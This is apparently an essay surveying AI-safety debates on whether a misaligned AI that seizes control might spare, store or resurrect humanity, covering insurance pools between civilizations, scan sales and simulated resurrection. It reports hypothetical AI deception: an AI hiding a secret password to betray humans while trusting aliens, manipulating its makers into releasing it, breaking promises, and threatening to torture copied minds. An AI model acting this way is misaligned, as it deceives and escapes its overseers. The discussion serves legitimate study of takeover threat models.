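A civilization that does not yet know how well it will handle advanced AI, and cares a great deal about not dying, is in the same position as many alien civilizations. Before any of them finds out, they would all like to agree that those that succeed will set aside at least 1/1,000 of their resources to offer the AIs of those that fail, in return for sparing their makers. The agreement covers only civilizations that would have honored it if they had succeeded. Because the members don't exchange messages, the agreement relies on the successful ones reasoning updatelessly, which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning that they had succeeded.

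Greenblatt's simplified example has three inhabited planets of equal measure and nothing else. Each independently has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and everyone knows all this. The inhabitants of each planet would give as much as 1/1,000 of their future resources to avoid dying. Greenblatt says this may be irrational but assumes they still endorse it after reflection. He also puts the planets in the same universe, so that those that keep control can eventually trade directly with the AIs that took over the others. The table shows the four possible results if each surviving planet gives the full 1/1,000 whenever another planet has lost control.

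| Planets that succeed | Probability | Civilizations that die without the agreement | Civilizations that die with it | Payment to each AI that took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | none needed |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 2/1,000 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2 | 0 | 1/2,000 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | nothing |

Each civilization's chance of dying falls from 50% to 12.5%. A civilization gives up resources only if it succeeds and at least one of the others fails, which has a 3 in 8 chance of happening. On average, it gives up 0.0375% of what a winning planet would own.

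The AIs gain as well. Take one that has just seized its planet and knows nothing about the other two. There is a 25% chance that both succeeded, a 50% chance that one did and a 25% chance that neither did, so it can expect an average payment of

0.25 × 2/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/2,000 = 0.00075

of a winning planet's resources. If sparing people uses one billionth of what the AI owns, it expects to receive 750,000 times what it gives up. An AI that had to bind itself before learning how the others fared would accept on these figures, and would then spare its makers even if all three planets had failed. Greenblatt claims only that everyone lives if at least one planet succeeds.

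The agreement can also work when the odds are much worse than even. If 85 of every 100 members fail and each of the 15 winners gives 1/1,000 of its resources, the AI in each losing civilization still gets about 0.00018 of a winner's resources. Greenblatt notes that people who put the risk at 80% or 90% would benefit from the agreement if they cared enough about not dying, although they would have to contribute at higher rates than members of more competent civilizations.

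Matolcsi wrote in the comments that if he were starting again, he would put more emphasis on an insurance contract between young civilizations, though he expected it to look much like his simulation scheme in practice. His version also insures against living in a small universe, because civilizations that align their AI and find that their universe is unusually large would rescue the rest. Greenblatt doubted this part because he expected rescuing people in places with more measure to take more resources.

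### Who would pay

Humans today couldn't carry out the agreement because they can't see alien civilizations, make their own choices depend on what those civilizations would do, or reach them to help. As another commenter pointed out, a civilization's successor, probably the AI it builds if alignment goes well, would act on its behalf. That AI could work out which other civilizations are likely to exist and what goals their AIs have. Greenblatt concluded that people don't need to settle the terms now, as long as they choose well later in the worlds where they succeed.

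Whether humanity is covered depends on what its friendly AI would have done, but in the worlds where humanity needs the cover, that AI was never built. The same commenter thought this was less of a problem than it sounds, because an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should be willing to deal with partners who might never have existed, discounting what they offer by their chance of existing. On Soares's view of the risk, that chance, as judged beforehand, might be about 15% for humanity's friendly AI. The commenter thought this was the relevant figure, even if the friendly AI turns out to exist in almost no branches. But people who want insurance care about what actually happens to them, so they have some reason to prefer partners who turn out to exist.

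Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about how much the losers' own intentions contribute to their rescue. Matolcsi argued that if humans would give up resources to rescue others after winning, this is evidence that other winners would too, so humans' decision partly saves them. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers from a very different civilization, but not for genetic copies of people now alive, whose choices should resemble ours much more closely. Aliens clearly belong in the first group. Greenblatt's agreement doesn't require humans to deserve credit for their rescue, but it does require aliens to care whether humans would have rescued others if they had won.

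### Looking before insuring

Soares agreed that the three planets would make the deal if they had no other options. But he objected that competent civilizations can improve their estimates by thinking a little longer. By analogy, healthy people don't join a cancer insurance pool with a man who has smoked all his life (incompetence) and already has a huge tumor in his throat (the AI that is about to kill everyone). Someone may still give him money as charity. He could plead that the others would have wanted to pool with him before they checked their own throats, but they can answer that they never smoked.

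Greenblatt replied that this is the same difficulty as in counterfactual mugging, where an updateless agent pays even though it knows how the coin landed. To make the analogy exact, he replaced the coin with the question of whether the 20th digit of pi is odd. Omega doesn't know the digit when it makes its offer, and you could look it up before choosing. Similarly, suppose further thought would show each planet that its risk of takeover is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. While their estimates are still 50%, all the planets would rather make the deal than think first and then decide whether it still suits them.

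Greenblatt also moved the smoker's choice back to the age of ten, before the first cigarette. In his example, each member of a society of selfish people has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A child who commits to paying a millionth of that fortune could get excellent health insurance in case the fortune never comes. Greenblatt thought many people would accept, and pointed out that some already buy life insurance early for a similar reason. He attributed the absence of broader schemes, in which young people insure their whole future income, to irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection. Adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are bad risks to sign up first, is close to Soares's complaint. The analogy with ordinary insurance therefore helps Greenblatt only if members do not know their own risk when they join, or reason as though they did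 not.

### Commitment and ignorance

Soares thought Greenblatt's description encouraged a common mistake about logical decision theory. On his account, the theory does not tell agents to honor commitments they made, or would have made, while they lacked information. His example was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and takes you to town only after predicting that you will pay on arrival. Soares would pay at the cash machine because when he imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert, and this reasoning doesn't depend on an earlier promise.

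Soares expects some successful civilizations to make payments on the same grounds. They would look back over their history for places where it could have gone wrong, find whoever has the power to save the people in those branches, and pay them. They would prefer a world where everyone lives and the survivors are slightly poorer to one where the lost branches die. But this concern for their own lost branches does little to help a civilization that is not one of them and is so likely to fail that it would mostly add losses to the pool.

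Soares also thought that a competent civilization would have better uses for its insurance resources than covering strangers. For example, it might contain a few rogues with a small chance of launching an AI too early, and it could probably work out exactly what that AI would want and make it an offer directly. He guessed that options like this would use up the resources before any civilization insured humanity, unless it was acting out of charity.

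Greenblatt agreed with this account of the theory. He said he talks about what people "would have committed to" because it is easier to follow. The remaining dispute was over which facts a successful civilization should set aside when it decides.

Soares admitted that nobody has a good theory of how to be updateless about logical facts, such as digits of pi, but he offered a rough test. Someone who makes an offer like Omega's will pay you if your decision doesn't depend on a certain fact, and you should accept if the payment is worth more than being able to use that fact. A late digit of pi has almost no other use, so you lose almost nothing by ignoring it. But a civilization's competence is closely tied to its ability to reason at all, and an offer that requires ignoring that competence resembles a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. Soares thought competent civilizations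 would rightly suspect that the others were trying to cheat them.

The commenter who had asked who would act gave a partial answer. The AI making the decision is separate from the civilization that built it, and could ignore how competent its makers were without necessarily reasoning any worse. It could use all the physical facts about another civilization's history up to roughly the present stage, but leave out the logical facts that determine whether a civilization with that history succeeds. The civilization's competence would then be much more like a digit of pi. A successful AI could therefore decide this way, but whether it would want to depends on its values and those of its makers, including whether people who are already safe would still honor what they wanted when they were afraid.

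Greenblatt's last reply was that the agreement doesn't require fooling any competent civilization. The pool could be limited to civilizations that Soares would consider about as competent as ours, and at the time he put humanity's chance of avoiding takeover at around 15%. Any of them might be among those that avoid it. Greenblatt conceded that basing an agreement on one person's impression of competence is arbitrary, but a better scheme would only improve on it. The objection about the tumor then loses much of its force, because no one yet knows which civilizations in the pool will fail, though there is a risk that they will all fail for the same reason.

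### If the members fail together

Independence does most of the work in the three-planet example. Suppose instead that alignment is either easy everywhere or hard everywhere, with equal probability, and that each planet succeeds 90% of the time if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. A planet's overall chance of success is still 50%. The chance that all three fail is now

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365,

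so the agreement lowers each civilization's risk of death from 50% only to 36.5%. If all the planets always succeeded or failed together, it would save nobody.

A larger pool can make up for some of this. With a hundred planets and the same odds, about ten would succeed even in the hard case and could contribute resources to rescue the other ninety. The outcome in a large pool depends on the share of members that succeed when alignment is hard, and on whether their contributions are enough when divided among everyone else.

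Greenblatt argued that this share should be big enough. He thought that even in the hardest tenth of the cases in which an AI takes over our world, more than 0.1% of comparable civilizations would remain in control. If exactly 0.1% succeeded and each gave 1/1,000 of its resources, every losing AI would receive about a millionth of a winner's resources. That is a thousand times the amount needed if sparing people takes a billionth. The figure assumes that the successes are not concentrated in universes with very little measure. Greenblatt himself was much more hopeful. He put the risk of takeover at 35% and guessed that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of civilizations in a similar position would avoid it.

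Soares restated the argument with winners giving up less. If winners spend a millionth of their resources, one civilization in a thousand wins, and the AI wants a thousandfold markup for distance, transaction fees and competing offers, humanity could still expect a trillionth of the universe to be spent on it. Soares had estimated that a universe has roughly 2⁷⁵ stars, or about 4 × 10²², so a trillionth would be about 40 billion stars.

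Soares disputed the one-in-a-thousand figure. He thought there was a decent chance that failures are extremely correlated across the pool, in large part because alignment might be a problem that Earth can't come close to solving but that dath ilan, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional world with much better coordination than ours, could solve. If so, a pool of aliens who look as unprepared as humans is hardly better than a pool of all the human branches that have split off in the last 12,000 years, and Soares expected few of those to survive.

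If one civilization in a billion succeeded and gave away 1/1,000 of its resources, each losing AI would get only a trillionth of a winner's resources, which would be too little if sparing people took a billionth. The members could widen the pool to include more competent civilizations, but those have less reason to join, as the example of the smoker suggests. So Greenblatt's scheme needs a group whose members are similar enough to want the same policy, but not so similar that nearly all of them fail for the same reason. Neither he nor Soares had a way to measure this. Greenblatt's 0.1% is a guess, but it does not seem unreasonably high for civilizations that each have a 15% chance of success by Soares's own estimate.

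A payment too small to save a civilization in every branch might still save it in a few. Soares suggested that an AI that learned its makers were insured might use quantum coin tosses to spare them in only a tiny fraction of branches. If the pool could offer only a thousandth of what the AI would require to spare them in every branch, for instance, people might live in one branch in a thousand. The insurance could then pay out in full and still barely change what anyone should expect to happen.

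### What the aliens would buy

Even a well-funded pool might buy an outcome that people wouldn't want. Soares doubted that aliens in humanity's position would be good at purchasing what people would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The aliens might pay the AI to give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, and many people might not survive that. The danger is smaller if the aliens ask the AI only to leave people alone on their own planet, as Matolcsi would. But the aliens would still have to work out, or trust the AI to work out, what being left alone means for creatures they have never met.

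Soares later questioned whether "insurance" is the right name for what people have in mind. When humans say they would rescue aliens from a hostile AI, they rarely add "but only if those aliens would have done the same for us", which looks more like general goodwill than a contract. Greenblatt's agreement includes that condition, and without it a civilization could plan to keep all its resources if it won and still expect help if it lost. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that, contrary to what his earlier arguments had implied, the share of aliens acting from obligation is not vanishingly small. He still thought whims were a strong competitor to contracts as a reason for aliens to help.

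Greenblatt also thought kindness was more likely than insurance to secure human survival. He expected insurance to matter only if kind civilizations had not already spent enough to achieve most of what further payments could. With that condition, his "wild guess" was that such schemes were 35% likely to matter on his own view of the risk from AI, and 20% likely on Soares's.

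## Recovering people after their civilization has been destroyed

Rewards and insurance are meant to stop an AI from killing people. If it kills them anyway, someone might bring them back by running stored scans of their brains, reconstructing them from records, or creating minds at random until the right ones exist. The first method requires the AI's help in selling the scans, but the other two don't require its help.

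### Selling scans to aliens

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares describes the sale that he considers a better hope than a deal with distant buyers. It would go like this:

1. The AI scans human brains before it destroys them, and keeps the scans.
2. It spreads through space until it meets an alien civilization, probably millions of years later.
3. The aliens care about the dead humans, and offer the AI paperclips for the scans.
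4. They run the scans and give the people a small part of their own territory to live in.

The aliens and the AI meet, so each can check what it is getting. The aliens can also see what this particular AI wants and offer it that, while distant benefactors would have to divide what they offer among all the goals an AI might have. Soares wrote in the comments under Matolcsi's post that what happens to saved copies of human minds probably depends more on whether aliens buy them than on offers from distant parties.

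Humans who succeed at alignment could be buyers too. Soares suggested that they ask every misaligned AI they meet whether it kept a copy of its makers. He thought that buying and running the minds of dead aliens might be a better use of their resources than trading with AIs in other branches so that they spare people.

An AI should need almost no resources to keep the scans. Turchin uses 10¹⁵ bytes as a typical size for a simulated mind, so scans of eight billion people would take about 6 × 10²⁵ bits. Even if storing each bit took a million carbon atoms, the archive would weigh about 1,300 tonnes. Greenblatt guessed that running uploaded people in a reasonable way would take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. By Soares's estimate of the number of stars, that fraction is about 1/250 of one star.

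The AI should keep the scans if

(chance of a sale) × (price) > (cost of making and keeping the scans).

If preserving scans of its makers takes 10⁻²⁵ of an AI's resources and a buyer would pay one star's worth of paperclips, a one in 250 chance of finding that buyer is enough to make it worthwhile. If a buyer would pay a billionth of what the AI owns, a chance of one in ten quadrillion is enough. The AI only has to foresee that aliens may be within reach, that some of them may want its makers back, and that they would accept scans. It doesn't have to predict what any particular civilization will decide.

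Making the scans is the difficult part. An AI in the middle of a takeover may not have the equipment to scan billions of brains, and a war could destroy many of them before they are scanned. Greenblatt noted that much of the cost lies in saving the person. Freezing people would be quicker. In the comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt described a possible outcome where an AI that cares very slightly about humans rounds up most of them and lets them choose between being frozen and being killed.

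Turchin gives AIs a more general reason to keep the scans. An AI that leaves people alive can still kill them later, but it can't undo destroying them. His message to future AIs has a section headed "Kill us in reversible way". He also suggests that an AI might want to simulate its makers' history to work out why no aliens are visible, which would give it a use for human data even if nobody bought it.

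### Simulating the people who died

One commenter on Matolcsi's post saw no real difference between his proposal and a simpler one, in which friendly AIs would simulate many possible worlds, using quantum coin tosses to vary the details. When people in a simulation were about to die, from a misaligned AI or anything else, the friendly AIs would take them out and let them live in the real world. A similar comment pointed out that, on this view, the only thing survivors would need to ask of a misaligned AI is that it kill people instantly and painlessly, since the survivors could simulate the same people themselves.

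Recovering people this way doesn't require a deal with the AI, so the price condition doesn't apply. The AI doesn't have to reason updatelessly, believe in other branches or want anything that survivors can supply. But survivors have to know whom to simulate.

Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, describes in more detail how a civilization could use simulation to bring back its own dead:

1. A future AI collects everything that survives from the past, including writing, video, DNA and any brain scans.
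2. It simulates human history from known starting conditions and steers it toward known outcomes. Homer, for example, has to write the *Iliad*.
3. When a simulated person dies, it records the state of that person's mind.
4. It leaves out moments of unbearable suffering and supplies only their effects.
5. At the end, it has approximate models of most people who ever lived.
6. It moves them into another simulation, an afterlife that may resemble what their religion led them to expect, and gradually teaches them what has happened.

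Turchin argues that simulating everyone would take fewer resources per person than reconstructing people one at a time. One person's life involves hundreds or thousands of others, whom the AI would have to simulate anyway. Evidence about one person also helps reconstruct others. If the AI learns that a town had a tower, for example, it can use that fact to help reconstruct the memories of everyone who lived there. Turchin thinks that even a physical version, with living bodies on a stage set like the one in *The Truman Show*, would need no more than one solar system.

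Survivors in another branch have records of the victims' world only up to the point where the two histories split. If the split came ten years before the takeover, the survivors have a living counterpart for nearly every victim over the age of ten, and need to guess only what happened in the other branch during those ten years. If it came five hundred years earlier, they have records of the victims' ancestors but none of the victims. Aliens in another universe have no records at all. Humans whose branch split off late are therefore best able to reconstruct the victims, but Soares expects nearly all of them to be dead.

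In a footnote, Matolcsi mentions the related hope that we are already in a simulation and that friendly simulators could save us even if everything here goes wrong. He left it out of his main argument because he thought people could not affect it.

### Leaving records for others to find

Better records would leave a future AI less to guess about the people it reconstructs. Turchin recommends that people preserve their DNA, record video constantly, write about their lives and take psychological tests so that such an AI can model them, which he calls digital immortality. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin*, he has also contributed to the Arch Mission Foundation, which tries to preserve human knowledge over very long periods. He also suggests leaving records on the Moon for a later civilization.

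A buried archive could be useful after a plague or a nuclear war, if Earth then lay undisturbed until another intelligent species evolved. It would be much less useful against an AI that tries to acquire all the matter it can, because the AI would take apart the Moon as well as Earth. The archive would survive only if the AI saw some value in it, in which case the AI could have kept its own copy.

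Radio signals sent before the takeover would stay ahead of the AI's probes, since the probes can't travel faster than light. But at a billion bits per second, brain scans of eight billion people would take about two billion years to send. Written records and DNA sequences would take far less time to send, but recipients would have to guess most of what was in people's minds.

### Creating minds at random

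Random reconstruction starts from a thought experiment that Paul Almond published in 2006. A technician loses the file containing someone's brain scan. He writes a program that fills a file of the same length with ones and zeros from a quantum process, then runs the result as a mind. If many-worlds is true, every possible file appears in some branch, including the lost one.

Suppose the file is three bits long and the lost version was 101. The program produces eight equally weighted branches, one for each possible file, and one of them contains 101. For a file of n bits there are 2ⁿ possibilities, and the right one has a measure of 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 10¹⁵, the person comes back in a share of branches so small that Turchin compares it to not coming back.

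Most of the other branches contain meaningless code, and some contain minds that are damaged or not human. For every correct file of n bits, there are n files with one wrong bit, about n²/2 with two wrong bits, and so on. A single wrong bit in a brain scan might not matter, but for each good copy there would be enormous numbers of seriously damaged ones, and some of those might suffer.

Turchin's *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation* proposes choosing at random only the details about a dead person that nobody knows. A program starts with a general model of a human mind, in which any parameter settings produce a more or less normal person. It then adds all surviving information about the dead person and uses quantum coin tosses to fill the gaps.

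In his example, Bob wants to bring back a friend and knows that the friend's surname was either Smith or Simpson. For simplicity, the two possible friends differ only in surname. In one world the friend was Smith, and in another world of equal measure he was Simpson. Both Bobs toss a quantum coin to decide which person to create.

| | Measure of Smith created | Measure of Simpson created |
|---|---|---|
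| World where Smith died | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| World where Simpson died | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Neither Bob can be sure of getting his own friend back. But between them they create as much of Smith, and as much of Simpson, as there was before. The same works for any amount of missing information. If n bits are missing, there are 2ⁿ possible people, and suppose each of them died in one of 2ⁿ equally weighted worlds. Each world creates a given person with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the total is

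2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1.

Each world has to create only one mind for each person it has lost. A Bob who creates none but hopes others will recreate his friend is cheating. Turchin thinks participants could estimate how many people will cheat, and those with more resources could create extra minds to compensate.

A destroyed civilization can't create anyone, so the survivors would have to create its share of people too. If survivors hold a share p of the measure, each surviving world must make up for (1 − p)/p destroyed worlds. If p is 10%, that is nine worlds, or 72 billion people at eight billion per world. If only one world in a billion survives, it is about 8 × 10¹⁸ people. The resources required grow as survivors become rarer, much as they do when survivors compensate AIs for sparing people, but running a mind may take far fewer resources than compensating an AI for a planet.

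The sum also assumes that the generator produces people in the same proportions as history did. The commenter MakoYass objected that people's minds are products of the lives they led, so setting the parameters independently would mostly produce people who could never have existed, with memories that contradict each other, personalities that don't fit their experiences, or skills they never practiced. To get the proportions right, survivors would have to simulate whole human histories chosen at random, most of them fairly miserable. MakoYass imagined this taking several billion stars for a billion years.

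Turchin replied that one simulated life is enough for each person. The simulation would start from the known facts and choose the unknown ones at random, so that memories and personality develop together. He expected it to use a small fraction of one star's energy for less than a thousand years. A commenter replied that it is still very hard to tell how many of the resulting lives would be fictional. This seems to be the weakest part of the scheme, because if most of the simulated people never lived anywhere, survivors would be creating many new people and recovering few victims.

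Mike Perry, a longtime advocate of cryonics, proposes something similar, called "parallel recreation". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead* contrasts it with attempts to work out where every atom was in the past, which Perry considers implausible because of quantum uncertainty. He would accept that some information is gone and use "informed guesswork". He argues that in an infinite set of universes, anyone who fits the surviving records is an authentic version of someone who really lived.

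### Whether a copy saves anyone

All of these methods produce someone who remembers being the victim, or at least someone very like the victim. Turchin accepts this as survival. He argues that if there are no souls, a theory of identity that allows copying is probably true. As a test, he proposes that a copy is the same person if it could not tell from its own experience that it was a copy.

A commenter on Turchin's post instead defined identity by causal or biographical continuity, and pointed out that random reconstruction then fails. The commenter didn't want to be created in other branches and felt no duty to do the same for others. They also noted that if every version of a person exists somewhere, some versions agreed to be brought back and others refused. Turchin replied that his method would use all available biographical data and leave out anyone who didn't want to return. He added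 that because the data came from the original person, the copy has some causal connection to them.

That reply works better for some cases than for others. A brain scan taken by the AI and a diary found by aliens both come from the victim, but a civilization in another universe that generates the same mind by chance has received nothing from the victim. Someone who thinks identity requires a causal connection could accept the sale of scans as a rescue and reject random reconstruction. Someone who thinks it requires the same living body would reject both.

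Wei Dai raised the last possibility in the comments under Soares's post. Soares had asked why anyone would hope for payments from distant aliens rather than for aliens to recreate us by simulation. Wei Dai answered that if people or aliens value physical continuity, the aliens have a reason to pay for people's bodies to survive and not just their minds. Matolcsi has a similar preference, so he would pay an AI less for running copies than for leaving people alone.

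People can also be strict about who counts as themselves. Soares described a friend who tossed a quantum coin to decide who would get a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would eat it. By that standard, even a counterpart who split off a few seconds ago is someone else. Soares admitted that it is easier to argue that kind aliens will wake up a person who has your genes and childhood but split off from you years ago. But he didn't think it was honest to present this as a reason to believe that you won't really die.

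Even if a copy is the same person, it is unclear what making one adds. If many-worlds is true and some branches that split off shortly before the takeover survived, people almost identical to the victims are already alive there without having been rescued. But they don't remember the takeover. A reconstruction made from the victim's last moments would remember it, so the victim could expect to wake up as that reconstruction. Someone who thinks about survival this way has a reason to want reconstruction as well as surviving branches, but someone who only wants people like the victims to exist somewhere does not.

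Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that people could use simulations to win any argument. He could promise to spend part of a good future simulating early Earths where everyone survives, then say it is wrong to claim that AI will kill us all, since most copies of us will live. He could also claim to refute people who expect AI to improve very quickly by promising to simulate many Earths where it improved slowly. The promise would change how many copies have each experience, but not what happens in base reality.

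Greenblatt agreed that common-sense morality is confused about such cases. But he pointed out that someone who cares only about base reality can still want survivors to pay AIs to spare people, because then fewer people there are killed. This seems right, and it means that Habryka's objection applies mainly to reconstruction. A survivor who simulates people at the moment of death and takes them out of the simulation prevents no deaths in the victims' branch. A sale of scans doesn't prevent deaths either, but it does change the victims' own world, where the AI holds real records of them that someone may or may not run.

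MakoYass objected, more practically, that many people would rather create new, happier people than revive the dead, because it would take a fraction of the resources. Turchin replied that we owe the dead a return to life, since most of them hoped for an afterlife and their work made our technology possible. His argument applies less well to strangers in other branches, who contributed nothing to the survivors' world after the split.

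### Buyers with bad aims

An AI that sells its makers' minds has no reason to care what the buyers do with them. In the same comment, Wei Dai warned that kind aliens may not be the only ones trying to influence what happens to us. Others might have a "scary" morality, and we can't predict what they would want to do to human bodies or minds. Soares also noted that hopes of this kind fail if aliens are very unlikely to be nice, though he thought the same problem applied to distant benefactors.

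Greenblatt considered whether some aliens might pay a huge share of their resources to use a dead civilization in rituals, and so outbid everyone else. He was skeptical that this would happen. He also pointed out that uploads can be copied for free, so different buyers may not have to compete for them.

Because the AI can copy the scans freely, friendly aliens can buy them even if someone else offers more. But the AI can then sell the same people again, to aliens who want to experiment on them or torture them. It could also threaten to torture them itself unless the friendly aliens paid more. Aliens known to care about human minds would be the natural targets for this threat, so they have a reason to decide in advance to refuse it, as Soares expects agents that follow logical decision theory to do.

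Reconstruction has the same problem, even though no seller is involved. Turchin warns that a hostile AI could simulate the past to bring people back and torture them. One of his answers is that friendly AIs could create so many other copies of these people that the tortured ones would be an extremely small share. This might reassure someone wondering what to expect after death, but it would not help the copies being tortured.

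Friendly aliens who reached the AI first could pay it to delete its own copy of the people after selling them one. They would then have to trust that it had kept no others, or search everything it owned.

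## The case that no rescue should be counted on

All of these schemes need someone who has the means to save people and a reason to do it. Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* because he thought that people who know a little about logical decision theory were taking the reason for granted. His example was a tweet in which Will Eden suggested that even a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. Put in order, Soares's argument against this goes:

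1. An AI that doesn't care about people will spare them only if it expects to get more of what it wants that way.
2. Good decision theory doesn't make the AI generous, because the theory only helps it get what it already wants.
3. Someone therefore has to pay the AI, and its makers can't.
4. Friendly civilizations elsewhere could pay, but the same resources would do more good in worlds they already control.
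5. That leaves the charity of strangers, which people have no grounds to count on.

### Decision theory and generosity

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever it expects the player to do, and lets the player take either or both. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes both. This surprises an onlooker who remembers that such agents take only one box in the original problem. They do so there because the predictor leaves the $1,000,000 box empty for anyone it expects to take both.

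A paperclip maximizer cooperates with similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma because it gets more paperclips that way. People who expect mercy from one make the onlooker's mistake of concluding that such agents like to cooperate. Like Omicron, people who build a paperclip maximizer by accident and switch it on have already handed over everything they had, so the AI gains nothing by giving some of it back.

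Several people have suggested to Soares, as a fallback, that training might leave an AI with some compassion, especially if several agents have to get along during it. He expects this to be about as hard to achieve as alignment itself. If he is wrong, people might survive because the AI cares about them a little, without anyone having to trade for them.

A commenter on the essay suggested another way decision theory might help. If an updateless agent set aside enough of what it had learned, it might not know which agent it was, and might then give some weight to everyone's goals. The commenter admitted that this could be crazy, and quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wasn't sure whether an agent should go back to the beliefs it held a few years ago or as far as a state in which it didn't yet know its own values or even basic arithmetic. Another commenter had a similar intuition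 but pointed out that an AI doesn't need to reason this way to take over the world, so its makers would have to build this reasoning in. Another problem is that an AI that wants paperclips gets fewer of them if it acts as though it might have wanted something else.

### Bargaining before release

An AI's makers do have something to offer it until they release it. A paperclip maximizer locked in a box gets nothing, so it should be willing to promise its makers half the reachable universe if they let it out to take the other half. Soares's main objection is that makers who release an AI on a guess that it will keep its word give it no reason to do so.

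The AI could cheat humans without losing the trust of more capable partners. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that humans can't follow. It cooperates with anyone who understands its mind well enough to find the password, and betrays everyone else. An alien superintelligence would find the password and trade safely, while the humans would see only a mind that looked mostly trustworthy. Soares thinks a real AI wouldn't need the trick, because it would manipulate its makers into releasing it long before then.

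Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a laboratory whose young AI could grow into a superintelligence. A reckless rival is two months from building its own superintelligence, which would kill everyone and destroy the first AI too. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from an honest deal. But even if the AI could bind its future self, the laboratory couldn't tell whether it had done so, was lying, or was mistaken about how it would later think.

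They compare the laboratory to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If the salesmen can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, they bring out the broken ones, and their promises don't improve the odds. A weak AI might make a promise sincerely, but the superintelligence it becomes might feel no more bound by it than most adults do by promises they made at age four.

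Two superintelligences could do better. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. cousin_it proposed a similar arrangement for the two AIs of the coin toss. Humans can't take part because they can't read an AI's mind well enough to prove that it will cooperate.

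Competition weakens the makers' bargaining position further. A commenter on Soares's essay imagined people refusing to release a paperclip maximizer unless it promises them half the universe, while another laboratory is about to release a staple maximizer with no conditions. The paperclip maximizer can refuse and stay in its box, on the understanding that the staple maximizer will make three quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. People then get nothing, and both AIs do better than under the humans' terms, which would have given the paperclip maximizer half the universe and the staple maximizer nothing.

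Soares also argues that anyone able to make a safe bargain with a misaligned AI wouldn't need the bargain. They would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to verify that it understood what they wanted and would keep its word. With that ability, they could keep the AI switched off unless it wrote the code for a new AI that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what people value. If it refused, they could store it and try another. The same commenter doubted that this would work, since all the AIs that people might build could share a policy of refusing any offer of less than half the universe. Still, both bargains require people to verify what an AI will do after it becomes much smarter than they are, which would mean solving much of the alignment problem.

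### Why friends elsewhere might not pay

Survivors with a superintelligence of their own could check what another AI would do, so Soares needs a separate reason to think they wouldn't trade with it. His reason is that friendly civilizations would have to fill about half a universe with paperclips to secure half of this one for humanity. Making paperclips takes the fewest resources in a universe where a paperclip maximizer is already at work, and creating good lives takes the fewest where a friendly AI is. Distant civilizations that want to do good will therefore do most of it in their own universes.

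When a commenter suggested that surviving human branches might trade for a rescue, Soares gave the same answer. They could fill half of their own universe with happy people rather than fill it with paperclips in exchange for half a universe of happy people in a lost branch. He guessed that the trade would leave them worse off even without transaction costs, because people can have more fun together in one big universe than split between two small ones.

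This argument is strong if the good survivors can do grows at least in proportion to the resources they use. It has less force for someone like Matolcsi, who would give up ten empty planets to save one inhabited planet because he doesn't regard the people on it as interchangeable with new ones.

Soares also doubts that many other civilizations would refuse on principle to trade with an AI that had betrayed its makers. However many refused, they would deter the AI only if it lost more paperclips in trade than it could make from the half universe it gained by cheating. A commenter thought that this trade might be worth more than Soares supposed. For instance, an AI that mainly wants some particular thing not to exist could gain a lot from aliens who don't care about that thing and would give up almost nothing by agreeing not to make it. The commenter doubted that anyone could say with confidence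 which kinds of goals are typical.

If no civilization has a selfish reason to rescue humanity, people have to hope for kindness. Soares accepts that somewhere there may be aliens with so much matter that they would build piles of paperclips to save a few species. But they would have to be kind and choose to save humanity over everything else they could get with those resources. He describes relying on aliens to buy stored minds as "banking on the competence and compassion of aliens", after people have lost their own part of the universe.

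### Half the universe or a tiny fraction

In a comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt agreed that decision theory won't get people a large share of the universe. But he thought the important claim was the much more modest one that a misaligned AI might well spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. He complained that Soares set out to refute this claim, switched partway through to arguing about half the universe, and almost conceded the smaller amount when he came back to it at the end.

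The price condition shows how much the switch matters. Recall that survivors with a share p of the measure, who offer a fraction f of their resources, must satisfy p × f > (1 − p) × c, where c is the fraction that the AI gives up. If the AI has to give up half of everything, c is 0.5. Even survivors who offered all they owned would then need

p > (1 − p) × 0.5,

which means more than a third of the measure. At 10%, they would have to offer four and a half times what they have. If the AI gives up only a trillionth, survivors at 10% need to offer just over nine trillionths. Soares's argument about half the universe is therefore right for any value of p below a third, but says almost nothing about one planet or star.

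He discusses smaller amounts near the end. A star is easier to get than half a universe, but an AI could also turn it into a lot of paperclips, so someone still has to give the AI something in return. He doesn't expect people to get a star by bargaining before release either. He thinks a superintelligence could refuse even that if it became sure enough that they had failed to check its intentions. He thinks an AI would be easier to persuade if its last few stars were of little use to it. He says that if his numbers are wrong, people may get a few kilograms of matter on which to run a simulated world.

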